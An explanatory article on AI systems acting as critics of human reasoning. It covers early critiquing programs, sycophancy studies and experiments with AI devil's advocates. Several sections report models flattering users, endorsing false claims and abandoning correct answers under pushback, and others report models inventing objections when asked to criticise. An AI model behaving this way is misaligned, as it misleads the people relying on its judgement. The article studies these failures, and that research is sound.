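# AI as a critic of human reasoning, and how people check the critic

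## What does it mean for an AI and a person to check each other's reasoning?

An AI critic is an AI system that someone asks to find faults in a claim, an argument or a plan. Each specific fault it alleges is an objection. When a person and an AI critic check each other, the AI must look for faults in the person's reasoning, and the person must test the AI's objections before acting on them. If the AI doesn't look for faults, its agreement is worthless as a check. Language models are already prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If the person doesn't test the objections, the AI's mistakes end up in a decision that appears to have been reviewed.

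### An example, and the terms it needs

Suppose an analyst at a retail chain wants to know whether a sales training programme worked. The branches that took part grew faster over the following quarter than those that did not, so she concludes that the training raised sales. Before the report goes to the board, she shows it to an AI critic, which raises two objections. The first is that head office chose those branches because they were already growing, so they would probably have outgrown the rest anyway. The second is that two of the trained branches opened new sites that quarter, which would have raised their sales regardless of the training. She checks both. The memo announcing the programme confirms why head office chose those branches, but the property department's list of openings shows no new site at any trained branch.

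The objection about selection is sound, but the training may well have raised sales anyway. The analyst no longer has a reason to think it did, and to get one she would have to do something like compare the trained branches with untrained ones that had been growing at the same pace beforehand. Until then, she would also have no support for telling the board that the training failed.

The objection about new sites is unsound. It is also a false alarm, an objection to something that was correct, because her sales figures for those two branches were right. Unsound objections are usually false alarms, but not always. Suppose the AI had said that head office picked the *weakest* branches. That objection would also be unsound, but it would not be a false alarm, because the comparison would still be faulty.

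A miss is a real fault that the AI critic does not raise. If the trained branches also cut their prices that quarter and the AI did not mention it, nothing in its reply would show the miss. The person's duty to test the AI's objections does not protect against this, since she can only test the objections she receives. A short list of objections is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the argument holds.

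She rules on each objection, marking it upheld, rejected or unresolved. She upholds the one about selection and rejects the one about new sites. If the memo had gone missing and nobody at head office had remembered how they picked the branches, she should have marked the selection objection unresolved, and the report to the board should have stated the doubt.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Here, the analyst would believe the AI's false claim about new sites and remove two good branches from her data. Underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right, and a false alarm can lead to it. The analyst might find that there were no new sites, decide that the AI makes things up, and also dismiss its selection objection, which was correct and was its most important point.

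The same AI could have served her in other roles. As an adviser, it would answer the question itself ("the training probably had little effect"), and she would weigh that answer against her own. As an assistant, it would run the comparison and write the report. In either role, her own argument may never be examined. A persuader is easier to confuse with a critic, since both give her reasons to think that she is wrong. But a persuader succeeds when she changes her mind, while a critic succeeds when its objections help her reach the right conclusion, so she only has to consider the objection about new sites fairly, not accept it. One chatbot can shift between these roles within a conversation, for instance by raising an objection and then offering to rewrite the conclusion for her.

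### Programs that commented on a plan

In medical computing, this division of labour is more than forty years old. The best-known expert systems of the 1970s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, gave answers. MYCIN, from Stanford, took in data about an infection and recommended a treatment. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, the anaesthesia researcher Perry Miller (1983) described ATTENDING, a program that instead took a physician's plan for an anaesthetic and criticised it. He objected that programs that simulate a physician's decisions in practice try to tell physicians how to practise medicine, and he saw both medical and medicolegal advantages in avoiding that. At the time he was using ATTENDING experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents.

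*Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes a case in which a physician uses ATTENDING's menus to enter the patient's details, the operation and the plan. The patient has a history of severe asthma and may have low blood volume, and the physician proposes to start the anaesthetic with thiopental. ATTENDING's reply warns that the asthma could lead to an airway spasm and the low blood volume to a fall in blood pressure. It then discusses ketamine as an alternative, since ketamine supports blood pressure and opens the airways. The physician chooses the final plan.

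ATTENDING was built on a network in which each link stood for an action, such as giving a particular drug, and carried a list of that action's risks. A complete plan was a path through the network. The program traced the physician's path, looked for other paths with fewer risks, and refined the comparison with rules for the particular context. It then passed whatever deserved discussion to a module that assembled English sentences from fragments. Its critiques could include only the risks that its builders had entered, which also limited the mistakes it could make.

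A sister program, VQ-ATTENDING, did the same for ventilator settings after working out which treatment goals applied to the patient. Rennels and Miller asked what such a program should do when the physician's goals differ from the ones it had worked out, and suggested that it might criticise the goals too. Any critic can face this problem. If the analyst's only task had been to report whether the trained branches met their sales targets, the selection objection would be true but irrelevant to that task.

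By 1993 the field had its own workshop and a special issue of a journal. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, listed critics for digital circuits and for programs written in Lisp, and recommended a 1992 survey by Barry Silverman as an overview. According to Hagglund, the user of such a system makes a proposal first, and the system then reviews it. He distinguished analytical critics, which evaluate aspects of the proposal itself, from differential critics, which compare the proposal with a correct or standard solution and comment on the differences. An AI acts as an analytical critic when it asks how head office chose the branches, and as a differential critic when it makes its own estimate of the training effect and reports that the analyst's is too high. A differential critic's objection is harder for the analyst to use, because she has to find out whether the AI's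 estimate is better than hers before she can rule on it.

Hagglund thought critics were typically harder to build than ordinary expert systems, because they have to handle whatever plan the user brings. But he thought they could be useful in more subjects, because a program that covers only part of a subject can still comment on that part and indicate how far the user should trust the comment.

Silverman and Mezher (1992), in *Expert Critics in Engineering Design*, complained that existing critics delivered their comments in a batch after the task was over, an approach they considered too limited and too often frustrating for users. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics*, which takes its examples from kitchen floor plans, describes a way to address this by building the critic into the design software, where it has information about the designer's goals and can make more focused, less intrusive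 comments. Building critics remained difficult, however, and Silverman and Wenig wrote that developers had to commit "prodigious effort" to apply them to limited domains.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, remove most of that work. One model can criticise an anaesthetic plan, a kitchen design and a sales report without anyone having to draw a network for each. But nobody has vetted its objections in advance, so the person who reads them is often the first to check them, and the duty to test them matters more than it did with ATTENDING.

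### The provocateur and the sparring partner

In a 2024 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Advait Sarkar argues for critics of this newer kind. He proposes that AI act as a "provocateur" rather than an assistant that advances a task in whatever direction the user has set. It would critique a report rather than write it, asking where the arguments are thin, what the author assumes, and whether the work is worth doing at all. He has everyday office software in mind, such as a spreadsheet that prompts users to state the assumptions behind a projection. He concedes that constant criticism would frustrate people, as the batch critics did, and leaves open how many provocations a system should offer and when.

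Sarkar also wants people to judge what the AI gives them. In his example, a history professor asks Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson and gets a smooth report of the "general consensus". He suggests that the system add questions to help the reader weigh the answer, or a map of the evidence on each side. The idea is good, but the questions and the map would come from the same system as the answer, so they need checking too. Sarkar listed benchmark tasks for evaluating provocateurs among the things still missing.

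Other writers call the AI a sparring partner, mostly without defining the term. Herrmann (2026), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, found 650 papers from 2015 to 2024 that used the term together with artificial intelligence and learning. After he removed the rarely cited and irrelevant ones, 16 discussed the relation between AI and sparring in any depth and another 25 mentioned it in passing. Some authors used "coach" or "tutor" as a synonym for sparring partner, while others contrasted those roles with it. Another synonym was "devil's advocate", someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view regardless of their own beliefs.

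In Herrmann's own definition, the AI cooperates with users but also challenges and competes with them. Its level of skill neither overtaxes nor bores them, so they can notice themselves improving or discover that they are already better than the AI. The AI may widen the range of ideas under consideration or prompt critical thinking about the user's ideas, the user's skills or the AI's own performance. Herrmann traces the idea of an AI that challenges a person back to critiquing systems.

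This definition suits training, but checking has different requirements. Boxers choose a sparring partner near their own level because they want to improve. The analyst wants to avoid telling the board something false, so a fault the AI withholds because she might find it too hard counts as a miss.

The part of the definition about the AI's own performance comes closest to the person's duty, but Herrmann found that the sparring literature covers it "only marginally". The main case he cites is from his own earlier work, in which a person asks the AI for a solution and then tries to beat it. Papers on creativity acknowledge that the AI can be wrong, but some treat its fabrications as tolerable because its only role is to widen the range of ideas. That is reasonable for brainstorming, where people discard most ideas anyway, but when the AI objects to work that someone is about to rely on, a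 false objection can lead them to spoil something that was right.

### Two hopes behind the design

People reasoning alone are poor critics of themselves. In *Why do humans reason* (2011), Mercier and Sperber explain this by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for convincing others and for deciding whether to be convinced. Someone trying to convince others looks for points in favour of their own view, so they would be expected to show confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and reading evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A listener has to reject bad arguments to avoid being fooled, but also accept good ones to learn anything. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier puts the resulting asymmetry at the centre of the theory: people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's.

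The laziness makes some sense. Almost any argument invites many counterarguments, and waiting to see which one the other person raises takes less effort than preparing for them all. This works only when there is another person, and the analyst writing alone has nobody to ask her how head office chose the branches. An AI critic takes the other person's place. She then judges its objections, which people should do well according to the theory.

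Some of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and must decide which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Mercier and Sperber report that about 10% of people get it right alone, but that the figure reached 80% in experiments where people solved it in groups. In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only once the others had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the cleverest member.

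Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested the asymmetry with a trick. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged what they took to be other people's arguments about the same problems, one of which was their own. Among those who did not recognise it, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected it. However, according to Discover's article of the same title, the researchers excluded about half the participants from the final analysis because they had noticed the trick, and these tended to be the ones who had done well on the logic problems. Some of those who remained may just not have been paying much attention.

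Even on Mercier's account, listeners do not always follow the better argument. He expects an inconclusive argument against a strongly held opinion to fail or even backfire, because the listener starts thinking of replies. An analyst who has already promised the board a success story may respond to a fair objection this way. The people in these experiments also believed they were judging other people's arguments, so the results may not apply to someone judging an AI's.

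The second hope is that checking a fault is easier than finding it. To raise the objection about new sites, someone has to think of openings among many possible explanations, such as price cuts or a competitor's closure, but the analyst can check the objection by reading one list. That list is a witness, a small piece of evidence that lets someone check an objection without redoing the work. The selection task gives this idea some support, because few people find the answer alone, but one group member who has understood it can usually convince the rest. Mercier and Sperber describe that pattern for problems with a demonstrably correct answer. The question of how head office picked the branches had such an answer, recorded in a memo. But if an AI objects that the professor's assessment of Jefferson gives slavery too little weight, she has no list to consult, and judging the objection may take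 her as much thought as coming up with it would have.

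## How is an AI made to challenge a person instead of agreeing?

Chat models tend to agree with people partly because of how companies train them. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The company trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chat model until the second model scores its answers highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this process trains the chat model to agree, even with people who are wrong.

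AI models tend to agree with users, and people seem to prefer answers that do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains a model on ratings like these has an incentive to make it agree with users, even though this makes it a worse critic.

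Approval probably doesn't fully explain why models agree with users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models revise their answers in response to many kinds of information in a conversation, and give too much weight to a user's unsupported claims. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models could answer correctly, added a claim backing a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when the user stated it as a belief. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference.

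That doesn't rule out approval training as a cause, since a habit learned from ratings could persist when nobody is rating the AI. But it suggests that the analyst with the sales report won't get better criticism by telling the AI she can take it.

Models also differ a lot in how readily they adopt a user's suggestions. When Shapira and colleagues mixed right and wrong suggestions in equal numbers, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. But Opus 5 also failed to adopt most of the suggestions it should have. When the prompt described the source as trustworthy, it adopted the suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

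### When the AI never objects

An AI can fail as a critic by never objecting, or by raising a sound objection and withdrawing it when the person pushes back. It may fail to object even when it can identify the error. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested five models of that year on a thousand films and a thousand novels. For each film, a model wrote two true and two false statements about the plot. It then marked the same statements as true or false without seeing its earlier labels. Finally, a user chatted with it about the film and mentioned the two false scenes as personal favourites.

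When asked to check its own statements about films, Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 94% of them correctly, excluding those it said it didn't know. In the chat, it accepted 58.7% of the false scenes, and congratulated the user on choosing a scene that never happens in the Bollywood film *3 Idiots*. DeepSeek's model accepted 64.6%, GPT-5 13.3%, Grok 4 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 very few. The researchers used the models' own labels rather than a list of facts about each film, so a few of the "false" scenes may be real.

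The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the work for its 2026 annual meeting, according to an article on Stuff by one of the researchers. The checking took place in a separate conversation, according to the same article. The models had therefore failed to raise an objection they could have raised, rather than telling the user that a scene was false and then taking it back.

Dutta and colleagues also asked twelve models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, and insisted there was one if a model didn't confirm it. On average, the models confirmed such a scene in 41% of films after the first question and 53% after the researchers insisted. The researchers estimated that about 12% of the films contain any reference to Hitler. GPT-5, which had resisted most of its own false scenes, went from 46% to 68%.

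### When the AI withdraws a sound objection

Researchers often test whether a model will withdraw its answer by asking "are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed 46% of their answers across seven tasks when challenged this way. Those models are long out of date, and the 46% is hard to interpret because it counts corrected mistakes together with abandoned right answers. Kelley reports for the University of Arizona's news service that a study there of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, found all of them more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics.

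Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a better-controlled test on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each trial, they showed a model a question and its own earlier answer, added one line of pushback and asked again. A matching trial left out the pushback, so that they could separate its effect from changes the model would have made anyway. Most of the roughly 760,000 trials used short moral stories and asked the model whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The table shows how much pushback increased the rate of changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of the models.

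| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the verdict without giving another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How models rank by how easily they cave in therefore depends on the kind of pressure. Sonnet 4.6 holds firm against contrary opinions, but a vague "I'm not convinced" moves it more. Opus 5's answers didn't shift under either kind of pressure, even on stories where its own repeated answers had been split. The nine other models in the main analysis shifted much more on such stories than on those where their answers had always agreed. That is a problem for an AI critic of arguments, since many objections are close calls.

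Moral verdicts have no answer key, so these trials also can't show whether a model corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. To distinguish the two, Huang and Zhang gave six of the models an arithmetic task, tracking two counters through many rounds of a small program. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer when the user stated the opposite, and it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. When its reply to pushback showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 was far more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one. Pushback made it recalculate, and under most of the polite lines the share of its replies with written working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%. About 85% or more of those replies ended with the correct answer.

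Suppose the analyst asks "are you sure?" about the selection objection and the AI drops it. If it explains why the choice of branches can't account for the growth, she can check that explanation. If it only apologises, she has learned nothing about the branches and should still find the memo.

Having the AI write out its reasoning before anyone pushes back may help. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a complete and correct derivation, pushback raised the rate at which it abandoned the answer by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when the earlier turn stated just the result. However, a derivation with a planted error also made the model more likely to keep its wrong answer when the user disputed it, and the benefit of a correct derivation was unclear on a fresh set of problems. With the moral stories, giving reasons helped the model keep its answer only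 a little, and filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument had much of the same effect.

Most of these models ran with their reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting, and none was defending an objection to somebody's argument. The numbers may differ for a critic that reasons for several minutes before replying.

An AI that never withdraws an objection would do well on many of these tests but be a bad critic. When the analyst provides the property department's list of openings, the AI should drop its objection about new sites. *FIGS* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench. In SYCON Bench, the simulated user pushes back for five rounds without ever giving a valid reason, so any change of position counts against the model.

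Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, respond to pressure and to evidence. In the pressure condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the evidence condition, the model received a reference note containing evidence for the right answer. Before any retraining, pressure made the models abandon between 17% and 74% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

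Training models to resist users often made them ignore evidence too. On a set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced how often Llama 3.1 gave in to users by 33 points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected itself when shown evidence by about 50 points. Training models both to resist users and to accept evidence reduced the problem without removing it. Shapira and colleagues found that, even without such training, prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources.

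Ma and colleagues found that all four models corrected themselves less often, on average, when a note was worded as the user's own opinion, beginning "I think", than when the same note was given as a reference note. So the analyst should probably paste in the list of openings instead of telling the AI what the list shows.

### Asking for a refutation, a role or a full list

The simplest way to get objections is to ask for a refutation instead of a review. A model can answer yes to "Is my conclusion sound?" but not to "Give the best case that my conclusion is wrong." In *IACDM*, a manual for AI-assisted software development, Moreira (2026) argues that models tend to agree when asked whether a design is good, but doesn't compare the two wordings.

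The film experiment gives this method some indirect support, since the models that went along with false scenes in conversation had mostly rejected them when asked to check them. But the checking step also lacked an enthusiastic user, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a finding that sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question rather than making an assertion, and Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim swayed models less when it came from a neutral third party than when it came from the user. The analyst might therefore ask whether the training raised sales before saying that it did, and present the report without saying that she wrote it. These suggestions are reasonable guesses based on tests with factual questions. A better test would be to count the sound objections that each wording produces.

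Assigning the model a role, such as a hostile reviewer or a devil's advocate, relies on a similar idea. The character has a reason to disagree even if the model tends to agree. Moreira expects that tendency to soften the character as well. Tukkinen (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Thinking*, did get more critical feedback after telling chatbots to act as experienced reviewers, but she also gave them real reviews to imitate, so we can't tell how much the role contributed.

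Moreira's own solution, the Interactive Adversarial Convergence Development Methodology (IACDM), gives the AI a fixed list of ways to criticize a design. It divides a software project into eight phases, and in one of them the AI must attack the planned architecture through up to 19 "lenses", each with a question and a type of failure to look for. For example, the AI uses the assumptions lens to look for unstated assumptions in the design and the security lens to work out how an attacker could exploit it with the least effort. Seven lenses always apply, while the other 12 depend on the project. The migration lens, for instance, applies when the software will replace an existing system. The AI records its objections in a grid of modules and lenses, which it can't fill in with general praise, and the project shouldn't move on until the critique is complete.

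A list of questions for causal claims might include who chose the group that received the treatment, and what else changed during the same period. The second question could have led the AI to notice the price cuts at the trained branches, which it missed in the earlier example.

Moreira used 12 software projects to test whether the lenses duplicate one another. The AI raised 1,100 objections, and the average overlap between one lens and the others was 11%. Every lens produced at least one objection that no other lens did, even under the loosest definition of a duplicate. Moreira had predicted that the lenses for assumptions and architecture would overlap most, but they did not overlap at all. The lack of overlap was surprising because follow-up studies of Perspective-Based Reading, a similar method for human reviewers, had found no significant difference between what people noticed from different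 perspectives.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether the objections were sound, because an unsound objection that only one lens produces counts as a unique finding just as a sound one does. Moreira also supervised the projects and ran none without the lenses, so, as the manual acknowledges, it is still unclear whether the method works better than simply asking for criticism. Two lenses, on governance and on sustainability, were never used in the first seven projects because of how the conditions for applying them were worded, and Moreira had to rewrite them. A list helps only with failures that someone has put on it and that the AI recognises as relevant.

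### Tukkinen's past reviews and three chatbots

Tukkinen, who studies human–computer interaction at Aalto University in Finland, had returned to research after a long break and lived ten time zones from her collaborators. She used chatbots to test ideas when no colleague was available. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all praised the clarity of her arguments without identifying real weaknesses. They sometimes mixed up versions of a draft and praised whichever one they took to be the latest.

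Her first remedy was to paste in peer reviews that her earlier papers had received from reputable conferences and journals, as examples of serious criticism, and ask the tools to judge new drafts in the same way. Their feedback became much more specific, pointing out overstated claims, an unclear contribution and too little discussion of how the work related to other research.

Tukkinen credits the human reviewers with diagnosing these problems. The tools found the same problems in other drafts, including drafts the reviewers had never seen. The method is therefore good at catching a writer's habits, but there is less reason to expect it to catch a fault that no reviewer has pointed out. Once she had dealt with the faults in a manuscript, the tools kept making suggestions, which began to make the text worse.

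Next she set the tools against one another, a practice she calls adversarial co-thinking. She put the same question to two or three of them, compared the answers herself and sometimes gave one tool's answer to another to criticise. Where they disagreed, she looked for something each had missed. Claude often defended its earlier wording instead of addressing the substance of another tool's criticism.

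She wrote the paper describing this in the same way, first asking each tool for a complete draft from the same materials. None of the drafts expressed what she wanted to say. Gemini's introduced grand concepts, such as "Interpretive Sovereignty", that went well beyond her experience. ChatGPT's was an impersonal theory of "articulation infrastructures". Claude's stayed closest to what she had actually done, but left out the points she considered most essential. When she supplied her own notes, ChatGPT complimented her on them and then used her experience to illustrate its theory. Claude offered two ways to narrow the paper, but after she chose one, it reorganised the text around the other, which she noticed only when she read the whole paper through.

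Some of the tools' framings did end up in the paper. Claude supplied the phrase "adversarial co-thinking", and ChatGPT supplied "articulation capture", which means that a writer absorbs a tool's preferred framing and mistakes it for their own view. Tukkinen says she kept both because they named things she had already observed. That may be true, but people don't notice articulation capture while it is happening to them, so her impression can't settle whether it happened to her. She also admits that she can't fully separate the tools' contribution to the style from hers. Claude once added an unrequested caveat that weakened her statement that human feedback had improved the paper.

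That feedback came from people she trusted to push back, who found substantive problems in drafts the tools had consistently praised. The process took her about as long as writing without AI. She refused to keep any sentence she couldn't paraphrase, and she thinks authors should read the final text on paper, word by word. She thinks the practice works only for someone who knows the subject well enough to judge the competing answers.

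This is one person's account of her own work, written afterwards. She changed several things at once and judged the results herself. Her account is a good reason for someone with a folder of old reviews to try the first step, which takes a few minutes. She leaves open how well it would work with reviews of other people's papers.

### Asking questions, and training models to ask them

An AI can also ask a question instead of making an assertion. The false claim "Two of the trained branches opened new sites" could lead the analyst to remove good data. Asking "Did any of the trained branches open new sites?" prompts her to check the same list without making a claim that could be false. But a question is easy to ignore, especially for someone who believes she already knows the answer.

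Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, trained models to ask about missing information. They built a test called GSM-MC from school mathematics problems. They had another model mark the key facts in each problem, then deleted one at random and reworded the problem to hide the gap. They kept 1,368 problems after removing those that were still solvable, had too obvious a gap or couldn't be repaired by asking a question. A model passes if it asks for the missing fact, receives it from a simulated user and then gets the right answer.

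In one example, Axel has 50 silver pesos, and Anna has twice as many silver pesos as he has and 40 more gold ones. How many pesos do they have together? Axel's number of gold pesos has been removed from the problem. An untrained model, Qwen3-8B, detected that something was wrong but asked whether gold and silver pesos have the same value, which could not supply the missing number. Told that they don't, it answered 150, ignoring the gold. With its reasoning mode on, it deliberated at length and gave a wrong answer without asking anything. The trained version asked how many gold pesos Axel has.

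The models first learned from example conversations, then practised by trial and error. They earned one point for a correct final answer and half a point for asking when information was missing, and lost half a point for asking when nothing was missing. Training raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, from 0.15% to 73.98% on GSM-MC, but the trained model scored only 41% when the researchers added irrelevant details to the problems. Training also raised Qwen3-8B's score from 17% to as much as 60% on a harder set of problems with missing premises that it had not trained on.

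These results show that small models can learn to stop and ask instead of continuing. It is harder for them to notice that head office chose the fastest-growing branches, because the analyst's figures are complete and the comparison is easy to calculate.

### An AI told to object will find something

Each of these methods makes an AI more likely to criticise, even when there is nothing to criticise. A model that defers to users will also defer to a request for objections, so it may still be doing what the user wants when it finds fault.

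The mathematics test gives some direct evidence of needless questioning. Before training, the models almost never asked for more information when a problem was complete. After both training steps, Qwen3-1.7B did so on about 6% of complete problems and Llama 3.2 on about 13%, despite the penalty for needless questions. In Moreira's projects, each lens produced at least one unique objection in every project that used it. There were about 92 objections per project, for designs with 8 to 12 modules. The designs could have had all those faults, or the AI could have produced objections under every heading whether or not there was a fault. Tukkinen's tools kept suggesting changes to manuscripts whose known faults she had already fixed.

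A request for criticism should allow the AI to report that it found no fault, so that it doesn't have to invent one. If the request includes a fixed list of things to check, the AI can say for each item what it examined and whether it found a fault. The person can also stop asking once the AI's complaints about the same draft become trivial or contradictory. None of this removes false alarms, and an objection that someone demanded is weaker evidence of a fault than one the AI raised while doing something else.

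## Do people reason better when an AI challenges them?

Long before chatbots, groups appointed a devil's advocate to raise objections. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) summarises management experiments in which groups with an advocate re-examined their views more often and made better decisions. Advocates seem to do best when they ask open, critical questions instead of declaring an opinion. But people who keep objecting worry about whether the group still accepts them, and they argue less persuasively for positions they don't hold.

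### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether it matters if an objector believes the objection. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. After a first ballot, the participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third person, B, either agreed with them or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, some participants believed that B held this view, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

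In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up, they varied whether participants knew what the advocate really believed, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent again did better. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She also says that one challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong. If so, even an unreliable critic could help, at least in a group where people are afraid to disagree.

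An AI critic looks like an assigned dissenter, because it objects when told to. The analyst with the sales report asked for objections, so she knows she would probably have received some even if the report had been sound. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model instructed to act as an advocate would avoid the weakness of human advocates and present "genuine opposing viewpoints", but dissent given on instruction is still assigned. A model may argue more fluently than an embarrassed colleague, but sincere and assigned dissenters made identical arguments in Nemeth's experiment, so better arguments can't explain the advantage of sincere dissent there.

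The result may matter less for an AI critic, for two reasons. First, a person can argue with the AI and get an answer, although some models give in so easily that winning the argument means little. Second, an objection backed by evidence that people can check, such as the property department's list of openings, doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Sincerity probably matters more for objections that people can only weigh, such as one about how harshly to judge Jefferson.

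Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups the same objection, telling one group that the AI was instructed to object and the other that it found the problem while summarising the report. The main experiments with AI challengers have varied other things, such as whose view the AI criticises and whether it replies to people.

### Better decisions

Chiang and colleagues used a task with known answers, so they could measure whether people ended up right. Groups recruited online predicted whether real defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone, saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group and then predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

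The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of RiskComp's training data. RiskComp was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of those involving these defendants. A good group would therefore follow RiskComp when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The researchers call this appropriate reliance.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. The advocate argued against either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's majority view. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

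The version that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion improved appropriate reliance by a statistically significant amount. The improvement was mainly for the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, where groups needed the least help. The version that only asked opening questions about RiskComp's recommendation slightly reduced underreliance, but this result was marginal. Arguing against the group's majority had no significant effect.

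The null result for challenging the majority is the most relevant to an AI critic of human reasoning. The advocate helped only when it got people to question another AI, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that people decide better when an AI attacks their own arguments. It also doesn't prove that challenging the majority is useless, and a current model might raise much better objections than GPT-3.5 did.

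Many decisions have no known correct answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a diversified portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. Participants chose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which each hold shares in many companies. They first built the portfolio without help, then revised it twice, using a different assistant each time, in random order.

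One assistant, RecommendAI, suggested funds to buy or sell when people pressed a button. With the other, ExtendAI, people first wrote down what they planned to do and why. The AI then inserted comments into their text, pointing out gaps and further considerations. It was instructed not to recommend particular funds. Its criticism was mild, but it responded to the person's own reasoning.

After using ExtendAI, people held funds covering an average of 3.0 more countries than before, compared with 2.3 more after using RecommendAI. The balance between countries also improved more with ExtendAI, while the balance between sectors improved slightly more with RecommendAI. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. They had set diversification as the goal, but the number of countries is only an indirect measure of how good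 a decision is. The results justify a larger study, but they are weak support for the paper's claim that ExtendAI led to "slightly better outcomes".

With RecommendAI, 86% of people felt confident in their decision, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed over the next two simulated years. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the recommendations may have made people overconfident, or that people felt less responsible for decisions the AI had suggested and blamed it for bad results. But the researchers invented the market prices, so satisfaction partly reflects how those prices moved.

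### More reconsideration

People can reconsider a lot without getting closer to the truth, so changes of mind are weaker evidence of better reasoning than correct answers are. They do show that a challenge had some effect. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, studied reconsideration among 45 design students who redesigned a website for reporting potholes, graffiti and similar problems to local government.

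All the students first worked on their own ideas for 20 to 30 minutes. Then 15 of them reviewed their proposals without guidance, 15 worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 worked with an AI agent built on GPT-4.1. The agent posted four objections, each from the viewpoint of someone affected by the design. Students in this group tagged the objections as useful or not and could indicate where they wanted more challenge, and the agent then posted four more. The written prompts followed the same steps as the agent's instructions, so comparing those two groups helps separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the steps. All the students then revised their proposals. The table gives the average for each group.

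| Outcome | Reviewed alone | Written prompts | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

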